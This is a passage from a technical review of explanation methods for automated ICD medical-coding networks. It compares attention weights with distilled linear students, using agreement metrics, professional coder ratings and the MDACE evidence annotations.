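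The second teacher is a hierarchical attention network, or HAN. *Explainable Automated Coding of Clinical Notes using Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Networks* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to medical coding. It cuts a summary into chunks of 25 tokens. A recurrent network reads each chunk, and an attention layer pools its words into one vector. A second recurrent network and attention layer then pool the chunks into a single vector for the whole document. All codes share both sets of attention weights, so the highlighted text is the same for every code. Dong and colleagues built a version with separate weights for each code, but it ran out of memory on the full set of 8,922. A linear student is therefore most useful for HAN, because it provides a separate list of coefficients for every code.

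The third teacher, *TransICD* (Biswas, Pham and Zhang, 2021), uses a transformer, in which the vector for each token can draw on every other token in the document, followed by label-wise attention. To help with the less common codes, training subtracts a margin of $3/n^{1/4}$ from the score of each correct code, where *n* is the number of training summaries with that code. The margin is 0.75 for a code with 256 summaries and 0.375 for one with 4,096, so the network has to give the rarer code a higher score to reach the same loss. TransICD covers only the 50 most frequent codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues used only those 50 because training it on the full set would have taken too much computation.

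The baseline was a logistic regression as simple as a student but fitted to the hospital's codes without any teacher. If a student matched its teacher no better than this baseline did, it would have gained nothing from being trained to copy the teacher.

### Agreement with the teachers

The comparison used summaries held out of training. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two models agree in ranking the same items, on a scale from -1 to 1. For AUC and F1, Wood-Doughty and colleagues treated the teacher's assigned codes as the correct answers, and counted a code as assigned by the student or the baseline if its output was above 0.5.

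| Teacher | Model compared with it | Spearman | Micro AUC | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | Student | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.416 |
| DR-CAML | Independent baseline | 0.036 | 0.936 | 0.353 |
| HAN | Student | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.454 |
| HAN | Independent baseline | 0.204 | 0.994 | 0.511 |
| TransICD | Student | 0.838 | 0.960 | 0.592 |
| TransICD | Independent baseline | 0.587 | 0.927 | 0.580 |

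The correlations appear to strongly favor distillation, especially for DR-CAML, but there is some doubt about the exact figures. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives the DR-CAML student a Spearman correlation of 0.498 and a Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their order, of 0.794. The 2022 version reverses the two figures and is more likely to be right, because both versions report a Kendall's τ of 0.608, and a τ of that size usually goes with a Spearman correlation near 0.8. By the same reasoning, the baseline's τ of -0.135 fits the -0.195 listed as its Pearson correlation better than it fits 0.036. Either way, the baseline's ranking had little in common with DR-CAML's.

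DR-CAML considers nearly every pair of a summary and a code very unlikely, so the rank correlation probably depends mostly on the order of thousands of codes that no coder would ever see. The log-scale loss trains the student to reproduce exactly that order, and nothing trains the baseline to do so. This would also explain why the baseline has almost no rank correlation with DR-CAML yet puts DR-CAML's assigned codes above the rest 93.6% of the time.

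The student's advantage is much smaller on the decisions themselves. If the student and DR-CAML each assigned ten codes to a summary, a micro F1 of 0.416 would mean they shared about four. The independent baseline would share between three and four with DR-CAML.

For HAN, the baseline did better than the student, perhaps because HAN assigned few codes. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, HAN had a precision of 0.632 and a recall of 0.300 on the full set, so it assigned about half as many codes as the hospital did. Its macro F1 of 0.036 indicates that it rarely got the uncommon ones right. A logistic regression fitted to yes-or-no answers could easily learn to predict the same common codes. For TransICD, the student and baseline had nearly equal F1, and the baseline had the higher Pearson correlation (0.662 against 0.539).

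The HAN result is a problem for treating matching outputs as a sign of faithfulness. By that standard, the independent model's coefficients would explain HAN's decisions better than the student's coefficients do, even though the independent model was fitted without any reference to HAN.

### Accuracy on the hospital's codes

A student can also serve as a coding model itself. The next table compares the students' and teachers' predictions with the codes the hospital assigned. The last column shows what share of a model's eight highest-ranked codes are correct for each summary.

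| Model | Codes | Micro AUC | Micro F1 | Precision in top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML | 8,922 | 0.972 | 0.536 | 0.701 |
| DR-CAML's student | 8,922 | 0.967 | 0.326 | 0.483 |
| HAN | 8,922 | 0.967 | 0.390 | 0.599 |
| HAN's student | 8,922 | 0.962 | 0.251 | 0.519 |
| Logistic regression | 8,922 | 0.937 | 0.271 | 0.541 |
| TransICD | 50 | 0.924 | 0.640 | 0.502 |
| TransICD's student | 50 | 0.907 | 0.478 | 0.479 |
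| Logistic regression | 50 | 0.864 | 0.533 | not reported |

The bottom row comes from Mullenbach and colleagues. Wood-Doughty and colleagues count TransICD's student among those that beat logistic regression on F1, but they appear to have used the baseline for predicting all 8,922 codes, a far harder task. Compared with a logistic regression for the same 50 codes, the student has a higher AUC but a lower F1.

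Macro F1 is harder to interpret. DR-CAML's student scored 0.142 and the baseline 0.011, but these scores may not be comparable, so the gap may not reflect a large gain on rare codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues report 0.224 for DR-CAML itself, while Mullenbach and colleagues had reported 0.086 for the same model with almost the same micro F1, so they probably used different formulas. The baseline's scores are nearly identical to those that Mullenbach and colleagues published, so its 0.011 may come from their formula. In the 2021 version the baseline scored 0.033.

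#### Why AUC survives and F1 does not

All three students lost a quarter or more of their teacher's micro F1, yet their AUC fell by less than 0.02. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, while F1 depends on which side of the cut-off each output falls. Suppose a teacher gives three codes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the first two codes are correct. If the student halves these values to 0.45, 0.3 and 0.05, the order is unchanged, so AUC is still perfect. But the student assigns no codes at a cut-off of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.

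Something like this may well have happened. Penalised regression pulls predictions towards the average target, which for most codes is a very small probability because few summaries have the code. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggested in 2021 that part of the gap arose because they applied the 0.5 cut-off to outputs they had not normalised into valid probabilities. TransICD is a milder example of the same sensitivity to the cut-off. When Biswas and colleagues added the margin for rare codes, micro F1 rose from 0.593 to 0.644 and micro AUC only from 0.911 to 0.923.

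A better cut-off would be enough if misplaced outputs were the only problem. Dong and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off trades precision against recall, and Wood-Doughty and colleagues left such tuning of the students to future work.

But with 8,922 codes, AUC can be high even when many wrong codes outrank a correct one. A micro AUC of 0.967 means that a correct code outranks 96.7% of the wrong ones on average, which still leaves about 290 wrong codes per summary ranked above it. For DR-CAML the figure is about 250. A few badly placed codes may account for much of both averages, and neither is a good guide to the quality of the top of the list, where a coder would look.

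The student's eight highest-ranked codes were less accurate than DR-CAML's, and no single cut-off could fix this because it wouldn't change the ranking. On average, 5.6 of DR-CAML's eight were correct, compared with 3.9 of the student's and 4.3 of the logistic regression's. An ordinary linear model would therefore have given a coder a better short list of suggestions than the distilled one. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suspect that fitting each code separately kept the student from learning how common the codes are relative to one another. This can't be the full explanation, since the logistic regression also consists of separate models for each code. The log-scale loss probably contributed too, because it gives an error at the top of the list no more weight than an equally large relative error among the thousands of codes at the bottom.

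### Two sets of snippets

DR-CAML has label-wise attention, so its snippets can be compared with its student's. For the code "foreign body in main bronchus", both models selected a passage containing "bronchoscopy performed showing large mucus plug on the left", though the student's snippet started one word earlier. HAN's student selected the same passage, which the physician in the original CAML study had also marked as highly informative.

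The close match is striking because the student uses the same coefficients for every patient, while DR-CAML computes new attention weights for each one. Wood-Doughty and colleagues take it as a sign that in this case the student matches how the teacher predicts as well as what it predicts. A simpler explanation is that the passage is the obvious evidence for the code, so any method that has learned which words go with bronchial obstruction is likely to find it. The study did not test whether deleting the passage changed DR-CAML's output.

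For a code for major depression, DR-CAML's snippet included "suicide attempt chronic migraine headaches depression", which a coder could use to justify the code. The student's snippet, "you were evaluated by psychiatry and will be transferred to", came from the discharge instructions and shows only that a psychiatrist saw the patient. But the student sometimes did better. For internal haemorrhoids, it found the word "hemorrhoids" in the medical history, while DR-CAML highlighted a colonoscopy that had not detected something.

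#### A classifier in place of the physician

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to repeat the physician's comparison with the students included. Mullenbach and colleagues shared the physician's ratings, but the file did not show which method had produced each snippet. The physician had also rated the snippets side by side, so there was no simple way to add new ones. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the ratings for 99 of the 100 cases and used it to predict how the physician would have rated each new snippet.

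| Source of the snippet | Predicted informative, out of 99 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DR-CAML's student | 52 | 34–54 |
| DR-CAML's attention | 48 | 34–53 |
| HAN's student | 47 | 33–52 |
| CAML's attention | 44 | 33–52 |
| Plain convolutional network | 42 | 33–52 |
| Similarity to the code's description | 38 | 32–51 |
| Logistic regression | 35 | 31–49 |

The intervals come from 1,000 sets of ratings drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities. They overlap almost entirely, so Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the methods essentially indistinguishable. In the 2021 version, the student scored 65 and DR-CAML scored 48, a difference reported as statistically significant. In the published paper, the student's score fell to 52 and DR-CAML's remained 48.

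The classifier was a poor substitute for a physician. It classified 67.2% of held-out snippets correctly, but its training data included other snippets for the same case. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues held those out too, accuracy fell to 60.6%. Rejecting every snippet would have been about 55% accurate, since the physician approved roughly 45% of them.

A worse flaw is that the classifier's design has no term for whether a snippet matches a code. It represents the snippet by 200 numbers and the code's description by another 200, and feeds all 400 into a logistic regression, which adds a score for the snippet to a score for the description. Given two snippets, it will therefore score the same one higher whatever the code is. The classifier can learn what kind of text the physician tended to approve of, but not whether a text supports a particular diagnosis.

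The examples support this. For a kidney stone, the student's snippet was a list of other conditions, including reflux, asthma and osteoporosis. The classifier gave it a 0.46 probability of being informative, higher than the 0.38 it gave the mucus plug snippet, which the physician had rated highly informative. The test therefore provides almost no evidence on whether linear students or attention weights give better snippets, and people would have to read the snippets to find out.

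### Rudin's objection and three replies

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against explaining a network with a second model. She argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if the second model matched the first everywhere, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong. A user who cannot tell which ones are wrong has no reason to trust any of them, or to trust the network because of them.

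Rudin also raises the problem from the metformin example, that a model can match another's outputs while relying on different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. The linear model could then reproduce the scores accurately but be wrong about how COMPAS produces them. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

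Wood-Doughty and colleagues quote the first argument and offer three replies. One is to measure how well the student matches the teacher and let users decide whether it is faithful enough for their purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg partly support this idea. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model and so will fail on some inputs, and that researchers should therefore ask how faithful a method is, and on which tasks or inputs, instead of rejecting it after one counterexample. A graded standard is reasonable, but the students do poorly on it. Rudin considers her hypothetical model untrustworthy even though it agrees with the original 90% of the time. The DR-CAML student's micro F1 against its teacher's decisions is 0.416, which is a different measure but still does not indicate close agreement.

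Another reply is to check each case, showing a coder the student's snippet for a code only if the student assigns that code too. This takes little compute, and it answers Rudin's complaint that users can't tell which explanations are wrong, at least where the outputs differ. But it leaves many codes without an explanation. If student and teacher assign equally many codes, an F1 of 0.416 means that the student assigns only about 42% of the teacher's codes. The check also doesn't solve the COMPAS problem, because two models can agree on a patient for different reasons.

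The last reply is to discard the teacher and let the student do the coding. The student's coefficients then explain the decisions exactly, because they produce those decisions, and Rudin's two arguments no longer apply. This is close to what she recommends. She holds that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, particularly on structured data with meaningful features, and says she has yet to find a high-stakes application that requires a black box. Discharge summaries are free text, though, and on them the student's micro F1 is 0.326, far below the teacher's 0.536. A hospital willing to accept that loss would also need a reason to distil a network at all, since a logistic regression fitted directly to its own codes puts more correct codes in the top eight.

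## Attention and a linear student compared by professional coders

Later in 2022, Kim and colleagues, two of whom worked at AKASA, a company developing automated medical coding, built attention and linear-student explanations for the same network. Six professional coders and two lay annotators rated the resulting snippets. The professionals found 62.34% of the attention snippets informative, but only 9.36% of the student's. This appears to be the only large comparison of the two methods by professional coders.

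### A network guided by code titles

*Read, Attend, and Code* (Kim and Ganapathi, 2021) introduced the network, RAC, for the full set of MIMIC-III codes. RAC reads up to 4,096 tokens and represents each as a vector of 300 numbers. Two convolutional layers, each ten positions wide, then make the vector at each position represent a 19-token stretch. Four self-attention layers combine information across all positions, so the final vector $h_n$ can contain information from anywhere in the summary. The self-attention layers receive no information about each position's place in the document. Word order therefore matters only within the reach of the convolutions, which is why Kim and Ganapathi could triple their training data by shuffling the sentences of each summary.

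CAML has to learn a rare code's attention vector from very few summaries, and about 60% of the codes in MIMIC-III appear fewer than ten times. RAC instead computes the vector from the code's official title, such as "Sinoatrial node dysfunction". A convolutional layer reads the title and keeps each filter's largest value, which gives a title vector $e_\ell$. Codes with similar titles get similar vectors and attend to similar text, so a rare code can benefit from its commoner relatives. The weights and the predicted probability are

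$$\alpha_{\ell,n} = \frac{\exp(e_\ell \cdot h_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(e_\ell \cdot h_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sigma\Big(\sum_n \alpha_{\ell,n}\,(\beta \cdot h_n)\Big),$$

where *d* is 300, the length of the vectors.

CAML has a separate output vector $\beta_\ell$ for each code, but RAC uses a single $\beta$ for all of them. Each position therefore has the same value, $\beta \cdot h_n$, for every code, and only the attention weights differ between codes. Suppose a summary has three positions with values of 4, 3 and -5. A pneumonia code with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gets a score of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97. A hip fracture code with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 gets a score of -4.15 and a probability of 0.02. Swapping the two codes' weights would swap their probabilities.

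This ties the weights to the output more closely than in CAML, which may be one reason RAC's attention makes good snippets. Mixing is still a problem, and RAC's four layers of self-attention make it worse than in CAML.

Kim and Ganapathi added the components one at a time. Code titles improved macro AUC most clearly, from 0.924 to 0.949. They also raised micro F1 from 0.574 to 0.580 and macro F1 from 0.110 to 0.114. Shuffling sentences raised macro F1 more, to 0.126. Averaging the network's parameters over training brought micro F1 to 0.586 and macro F1 to 0.127.

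### The two explanation methods

The attention version, xRAC-ATTN, uses the weights $\alpha_{\ell,n}$ directly. Its network is not quite the original RAC, however. Kim and colleagues retrained RAC with two extra terms in the loss, meant to stop frequent codes and their vocabulary from dominating the training:

$$L = L_{\text{BCE}} + 0.5\,L_C + 0.8\,L_T.$$

$L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. The other two terms rely on discriminators, small networks trained to distinguish RAC's vectors from vectors of random numbers between 0 and 1. $L_C$ uses a discriminator on the summary vector that attention produces for each code, and $L_T$ uses one on the position vectors $h_n$. Both terms are meant to push all the vectors towards the same distribution, however often a code or word occurs.

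The student, xRAC-KD, is a set of bag-of-words linear models, one per code. Kim and colleagues fitted it to the predictions of the original RAC, without the extra terms. For each code they minimised

$$\lVert q_t - q_s \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert w_\ell \rVert_1,$$

where $q_t$ is the teacher's prediction in log-odds (also called a logit), $q_s$ is the student's score, $w_\ell$ holds its coefficients and λ is 0.001.

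Both versions build each snippet from the four tokens with the highest average weight or coefficient and the five tokens on either side. Snippet length therefore can't explain a difference in ratings, although this rule may suit one kind of weight better than the other.

### Why log-odds suit a linear student

The students in the previous section learned the logarithm of the teacher's probability. This is almost identical to the log-odds for improbable codes but differs greatly for probable ones.

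| Teacher's probability | Logarithm | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | -6.91 | -6.91 |
| 0.01 | -4.61 | -4.60 |
| 0.5 | -0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | -0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | -0.01 | 4.60 |

On the logarithmic scale, probabilities from 0.5 to nearly 1 lie within 0.7 of a unit. If the teacher gives a code a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.5, the squared error is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.01 and the student 0.001, the squared error is 5.3, about 11 times as large, although coders would not see the code at either probability. With log-odds, the first error rises to 21.1 and the second stays at 5.3. Training the student on log-odds therefore puts much more weight on getting the confident predictions right, which are the ones coders see.

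Kim and colleagues call the change a fundamental improvement and credit it with their student's clear lead over logistic regression. Their student beats logistic regression on precision in the top eight predictions, which DR-CAML's student did not. Both students have a separate model for each code, so separate fitting can't have been the decisive obstacle for DR-CAML's student.

The new student kept 78% of its teacher's micro F1, compared with 61% for DR-CAML's student. The log-odds may plausibly have made the difference, but this is unproven because the teacher and the strength of the penalty also changed. Kim and colleagues did not fit a student to the logarithm of RAC's probabilities, which would have isolated the effect.

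### What the student costs in accuracy

The scores in the next table are for the full set of codes on the MIMIC-III test summaries, and each comes from a single training run. The logistic regression is from the original CAML study. The last two rows give partial credit for a wrong code that is close to the right one in the ICD hierarchy.

| Measure | Logistic regression | RAC | xRAC-ATTN | Student (xRAC-KD) |
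|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 0.272 | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.460 |
| Macro F1 | 0.011 | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.074 |
| Micro AUC | 0.937 | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Macro AUC | 0.561 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Precision in top 5 | not reported | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.694 |
| Precision in top 8 | 0.542 | 0.754 | 0.756 | 0.616 |
| Precision in top 15 | 0.411 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.486 |
| Hierarchical F1 (CoPHE) | not reported | 0.627 | 0.629 | 0.518 |
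| Hierarchical F1 (set-based) | not reported | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.545 |

Attention snippets do not reduce accuracy, because the network makes its predictions as before. The extra loss terms also made hardly any difference. Micro F1 rose by 0.002 and macro F1 fell by 0.001, although macro F1 should have gained most from better treatment of rare codes. Differences this small could easily come from the random starting point of a single run.

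The linear student's micro F1 is 12.6 points lower than that of its teacher, RAC, a loss of more than a fifth, and its macro F1 is 42% lower. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that the student performs "slightly worse" than its teacher and that distillation works "without sacrificing much accuracy". CAML had reached a micro F1 of 0.539 in 2018, three years before RAC, so a hospital that replaced RAC with its student would have a less accurate system than CAML.

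The student outperforms logistic regression, closing about 60% of the gap between logistic regression and RAC on micro F1. It closes only 35% of the gap on the short list that a coder would see, where an average of 4.9 of the student's top eight codes are correct, compared with 6.0 for RAC and 4.3 for logistic regression. Hierarchical scoring, which gives partial credit, raises the student's set-based score by 8.5 points and RAC's by 5.4, so somewhat more of the student's mistakes are near misses.

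Logistic regression may also be too weak a baseline. Kim and Ganapathi list another baseline, a support vector machine (a standard classifier that is often linear), with a micro F1 of 0.441 and no other scores. If it was a linear model fitted to the hospital's codes on the same data, distillation gained about 2 points of micro F1 over direct fitting, rather than the 19 points suggested by the comparison with logistic regression.

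Kim and colleagues also describe RAC as more accurate than human coders, a claim that deserves some caution. It comes from an experiment in which two certified coders assigned codes to 508 of the test summaries, choosing from a list of 4,075. The coders found 12.1% of the codes the hospital had assigned, while RAC found 55.2%. But RAC had learned from tens of thousands of summaries coded at the same hospital, and the two coders came from outside. The coders also worked for about 30 hours, which allows at most seven minutes per summary. Kim and Ganapathi put the normal pace for inpatient coding at 2.5 charts an hour, or 24 minutes each, though a full chart contains much more than a discharge summary. The experiment measured agreement with one hospital's coding, and Kim and Ganapathi say they are not claiming superhuman accuracy.

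### The ratings

For the human evaluation, Kim and colleagues used 3,813 codes that both versions had predicted for the same test summary. Each code came with two snippets, one from attention and one from the student. The question sheet gave the code, its description and the snippet, but not the method. The order of the two snippets varied so that raters could not learn which method had produced which snippet.

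Two groups of in-house annotators rated every snippet as highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The lay group had two people without coding experience, who worked full-time for two weeks. The professional group had six certified coders, who worked part-time for three weeks. Managers supervised both groups to keep the ratings consistent. A snippet was "highly informative" if it accurately explained the code. The bar for "informative" was low, since a snippet only had to explain the code adequately or relate to the code's description.

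| Raters | Source of the snippet | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant | Share informative or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional coders | Attention | 1,283 | 1,094 | 1,436 | 62.34% |
| Professional coders | Student | 145 | 212 | 3,456 | 9.36% |
| Lay annotators | Attention | 1,652 | 1,389 | 772 | 79.75% |
| Lay annotators | Student | 865 | 1,318 | 1,630 | 57.25% |

Even by the lenient standard, the professionals rejected nine in ten of the student's snippets. They also rejected more than a third of the snippets from attention, the better method, so a coder using it would still often have to search the record.

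Lay annotators also preferred attention, but by a much smaller margin. Professional raters scored attention 17 points lower than lay raters did, and the student 48 points lower. Kim and colleagues attribute the lay annotators' higher ratings to their limited medical knowledge. A likely example is a lay reader accepting "metformin" as a good reason for a diabetes code. American coding rules generally require a clinician to state the diagnosis, and coders may not infer it from a prescription. If the student's snippets often relate to the diagnosis without stating it, only a professional would object. With lay raters alone, the student would have looked like a reasonable alternative.

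#### Agreement between the two groups

The study measures agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of snippets that both groups put in a category divided by the number that at least one group put there. For "highly informative", agreement was 39.2% with attention snippets and 7.0% with the student's. For "informative", it was 18.5% and 5.0%. Kim and colleagues conclude that lay people cannot replace professional coders even with the snippets.

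If the two groups had rated the snippets independently, the totals in the table imply that similarity for "highly informative" attention snippets would have been about 23%, so the observed 39.2% shows modest agreement beyond chance. For "informative" snippets, chance would have produced about 19% with attention and 5% with the student, almost exactly the observed values. The groups agreed to some extent on which snippets were excellent, but the middle category meant something different to each, so the counts of highly informative snippets are safer to compare. Professionals rated nearly nine times as many snippets highly informative with attention as with the student.

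There is no figure for agreement among the six professionals. Their managers worked to keep them consistent, so thousands of ratings could reflect a shared convention, such as rejecting any snippet that does not name the diagnosis.

#### Two snippets for tooth decay

Kim and colleagues print one pair of snippets, for the code "Dental caries, unspecified", without identifying which method produced which. The four tokens with the highest average weight are "and right heart catheterization" in one snippet and "s p exploratory laparotomy" in the other, where "s p" comes from "s/p", short for "status post" (after a procedure). Neither phrase relates to teeth. Both snippets contain "dental extractions", but only among the five extra tokens on one side of the phrase.

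So a rater could have approved either snippet because of words that the method had not selected. RAC's position vectors describe 19-token stretches even before self-attention, so a large attention weight on "catheterization" may well reflect "dental extractions" a few words later. This cannot explain the student's selections, because each of its coefficients belongs to a single word. If the student selected the heart phrase, its coefficients for tooth decay are high on words about heart procedures. This is plausible, since surgeons often have decayed teeth removed before operating on a heart valve. Such words could help to predict the code without being able to justify it to a coder.

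### How much the comparison can establish

With 3,813 pairs, ordinary sampling error is below one percentage point and cannot explain a difference of 53 points. The uncertainty is larger than that because the pairs are not independent. The student has one set of coefficients per code, so if it picks bad phrases for hypertension, it will do so in every summary with that code. A few dozen common codes may make up much of the 3,813 pairs.

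The sample is also oddly small. The test set has 3,373 summaries with about 16 codes each, or about 54,000 correct codes. To reach a micro F1 of 0.460, the student must have found at least 30% of them, about 16,000. RAC should have predicted most of these too, since the student learned from its outputs. Kim and colleagues say they used the whole test set and selected all the cases where the two versions predicted the same code, so some further filter must have removed a large share. Without knowing the filter, readers can't tell which kinds of codes the raters saw.

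Restricting the evaluation to shared predictions probably helped the student, because it has no explanation for codes that it fails to predict. The restriction may have helped attention too. A code that a bag-of-words model can detect usually has telltale words, and Jain and Wallace's diabetes experiment suggests that attention is most reliable for such codes. The figure of 62.34% may therefore be too high for RAC's predictions in general.

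The design is flawed because the attention snippets came from the network trained with the extra loss terms, while the student copied the one trained without them. One of those terms acts directly on the vectors from which RAC computes its attention weights, so the weights may have changed even though accuracy did not. Taking attention snippets from the original RAC, or distilling the retrained one, would have been an easy way to avoid this problem. The extra terms are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference in ratings, but the experiment does not rule out that they contributed.

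The raters worked for the company that built the system, which might have made them lenient in general. But they had no obvious reason to prefer one snippet over the other, since the snippets were unlabelled and both came from the company's models.

The ratings don't measure faithfulness. The coders judged whether a passage supported a code, and nobody tested whether deleting a passage changed RAC's prediction. The student's rejected snippets could even be the more faithful ones. If the student predicts tooth decay from heart procedures, a snippet about heart procedures accurately shows the basis for the prediction, though coders are right to find it useless.

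### Why earlier evidence looked different

Wood-Doughty and colleagues concluded that a student's snippets were about as plausible as DR-CAML's. The new result contradicts that conclusion, but no human judgement, because their ratings came from a classifier.

The physician's judgments in the CAML study are harder to reconcile with the coders'. The physician approved 41 of 100 snippets from an ordinary logistic regression and 46 from CAML's attention. The coders judged attention more favourably than the physician did and the linear model far more harshly, so a difference in overall strictness does not explain the change. The physician saw four snippets side by side and judged different codes, which may have affected the results. The coefficients of a distilled student may also be worse evidence than those of a logistic regression fitted to true codes.

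Logistic regression learns what separates summaries with a code from those without it, whereas the student has to match RAC's log-odds on every summary. On the log-odds scale, the many differences among tiny probabilities still count. The student may therefore use much of its limited capacity on words that mark a general type of patient, such as a heart patient, for whom the code is only slightly less unlikely. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two models' coefficients.

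Three other features of the student could have produced poor snippets. These are also hypotheses, since Kim and colleagues did not analyse the rejected snippets.

The student's coefficients are fixed, so if a summary mentions diabetes under family history, in a list of tests and again in the final diagnosis, the word has the same coefficient each time. Which mention the student shows depends only on the neighbouring words, whose coefficients were not fitted to identify the best evidence. RAC can give the three mentions different weights because its vectors take context into account.

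Another is correlation between words. As in the metformin example, the L1 penalty may keep a word that accompanies the disease and drop the one that names it. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients of rare words more. If the fitting program minimises half the squared error averaged over summaries, as some standard software does, and we ignore correlations, the coefficient of a word that occurs in a fraction *f* of the summaries is pulled towards zero by λ/*f*. With λ at 0.001 and 47,724 summaries, that is 0.005 for a word found in 10,000 summaries. For a word found in ten, it is 4.8, which is more than the difference in log-odds between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99. The penalty could therefore remove a rare, specific term and leave common words that are only loosely connected with the code. This would matter mostly for rare codes.

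The third is the averaging over four tokens. If "pneumonia" has a coefficient of 3 and the words around it have coefficients of zero, its window averages 0.75. Four vaguely related words in a row with coefficients of 1 average 1.0, so the student would show those and leave out the word that names the disease. Attention is less prone to this because its weights sum to 1. Once a single position has more than half the total, no window without that position can have the highest average. Ranking single words first and then adding context might have improved the student's snippets, so part of its poor result could come from the extraction rule rather than the distillation.

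### Later work with coders

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with a linear student. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Kim, 2022) summarises the same ratings without adding new ones, and repeats the phrase about not sacrificing much accuracy. Li and colleagues cite the ratings as earlier work, but their own comparison covers attention, automatically linked medical terms and passages chosen by large language models.

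The 2022 study also left open whether snippets make coders faster or more accurate, a limitation Kim and colleagues acknowledge. *MKE-Coder* (2025) addresses that question more directly, but for a different kind of system, which gathers evidence for the separate components of a Chinese diagnosis code. Coders with intermediate experience judged its evidence on 100 records, and the study timed junior and intermediate coders in three scenarios. Nearly half of the evidence sets only partly supported the recommended code, so a coder still had to look for the rest. Full support was meant to let coders skip reading the whole record. The coders said that seeing evidence made them trust the system more, which is good only if the evidence is reliable.

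Evidence that people find plausible is no longer hard to produce. In *From Documents to Spans*, human evaluators judged 4,645 passages that a language model had approved as support for recorded codes, and found 96.81% plausible. This figure is not comparable with the 62.34% for RAC's attention, because the language model had already filtered out weak passages. The passages also justify codes already in the record, so a classifier need not have used them to predict those codes.

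## Attention evidence tested by deletion and against annotated records

Asking coders to rate snippets is slow and must be repeated for each new method. If coders instead mark the supporting text in a set of records once, a program can score any number of methods by comparing their highlights with the marks. Since 2024, researchers have combined annotated records with deletion tests to examine attention in medical coding much more closely than the earlier ratings allowed.

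### Records with marked evidence

Most of this work uses MDACE (MIMIC Documents Annotated with Code Evidence), a dataset of 302 MIMIC-III admissions that Cheng and colleagues released in 2023. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) describes how two teams of professional coders produced it. One team coded all the records and marked only as much text as it needed to justify each code, while the other coded a subset and marked all the evidence it found. Each team's marks average about two words.

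The usual test set is 61 discharge summaries marked by the first team, so a lot of valid evidence in it is unmarked. If a summary mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked one mention, a method that highlights all four has perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Some marks are also poor evidence. For a history of smoking, a coder marked only the words "in the distant past".

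MDACE's codes differ from those in MIMIC-III. The MDACE coders assigned ICD-10 codes from scratch, and a conversion table translated them into ICD-9. Li and colleagues found that the two sets of codes for a summary overlap by 37% on average. Of the 1,281 codes that MIMIC-III lists for these admissions, 725 never occur in MDACE. The same coding network got 78.0% of its top eight codes right when scored against the MIMIC-III codes and 55.3% when scored against MDACE's. A network trained on the original codes will therefore miss many MDACE codes, and most studies still score its evidence for the codes it missed.

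### Attention, gradients and their product

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test of attention on these records in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. They used PLM-ICD, a coding network built on a transformer pretrained on biomedical articles and clinical notes, and replaced its label-wise attention layer with a similar one that made training more stable. The modified network reaches a micro F1 of 0.600 on MIMIC-III, compared with 0.586 for RAC. As in RAC, all codes share one output vector.

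Edin and colleagues trained this network ten times from different random starting points, or seeds. They trained another ten with an extra penalty, devised by Cheng and colleagues, that pushes the attention weights towards the text coders marked in 181 training summaries. For each version, they compared several ways of scoring the tokens in a summary.

One of these is input-times-gradient. It multiplies the vector $x_n$ that represents token *n* at the network's input by the gradient of the code's output with respect to that vector, and takes the length of the result. The gradient passes back through every layer, so the score belongs to the original token, whereas an attention weight belongs to a position in the last layer. Edin and colleagues multiplied the two scores and called the product AttInGrad:

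$$s_{j,n} = A_{j,n}\,\left\lVert x_n \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_n} \right\rVert_2,$$

where $A_{j,n}$ is the attention weight of token *n* for code *j*, $f_j$ is the network's output for the code, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a line break has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient score of 0.1, its product is 0.05. If "consolidation" has a weight of 0.3 and a gradient score of 0.6, its product is 0.18, so it now ranks first. Because a length is never negative, AttInGrad cannot distinguish text that supports a code from text that counts against it.

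The next table gives averages over the ten seeds, with standard deviations for F1. F1 measures the overlap between highlighted and marked tokens, on a scale from 0 to 100. "No highlight" is the percentage of codes for which no token scored high enough to highlight.

| Training | Token scores | F1 | No highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
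| Codes only | Input-times-gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
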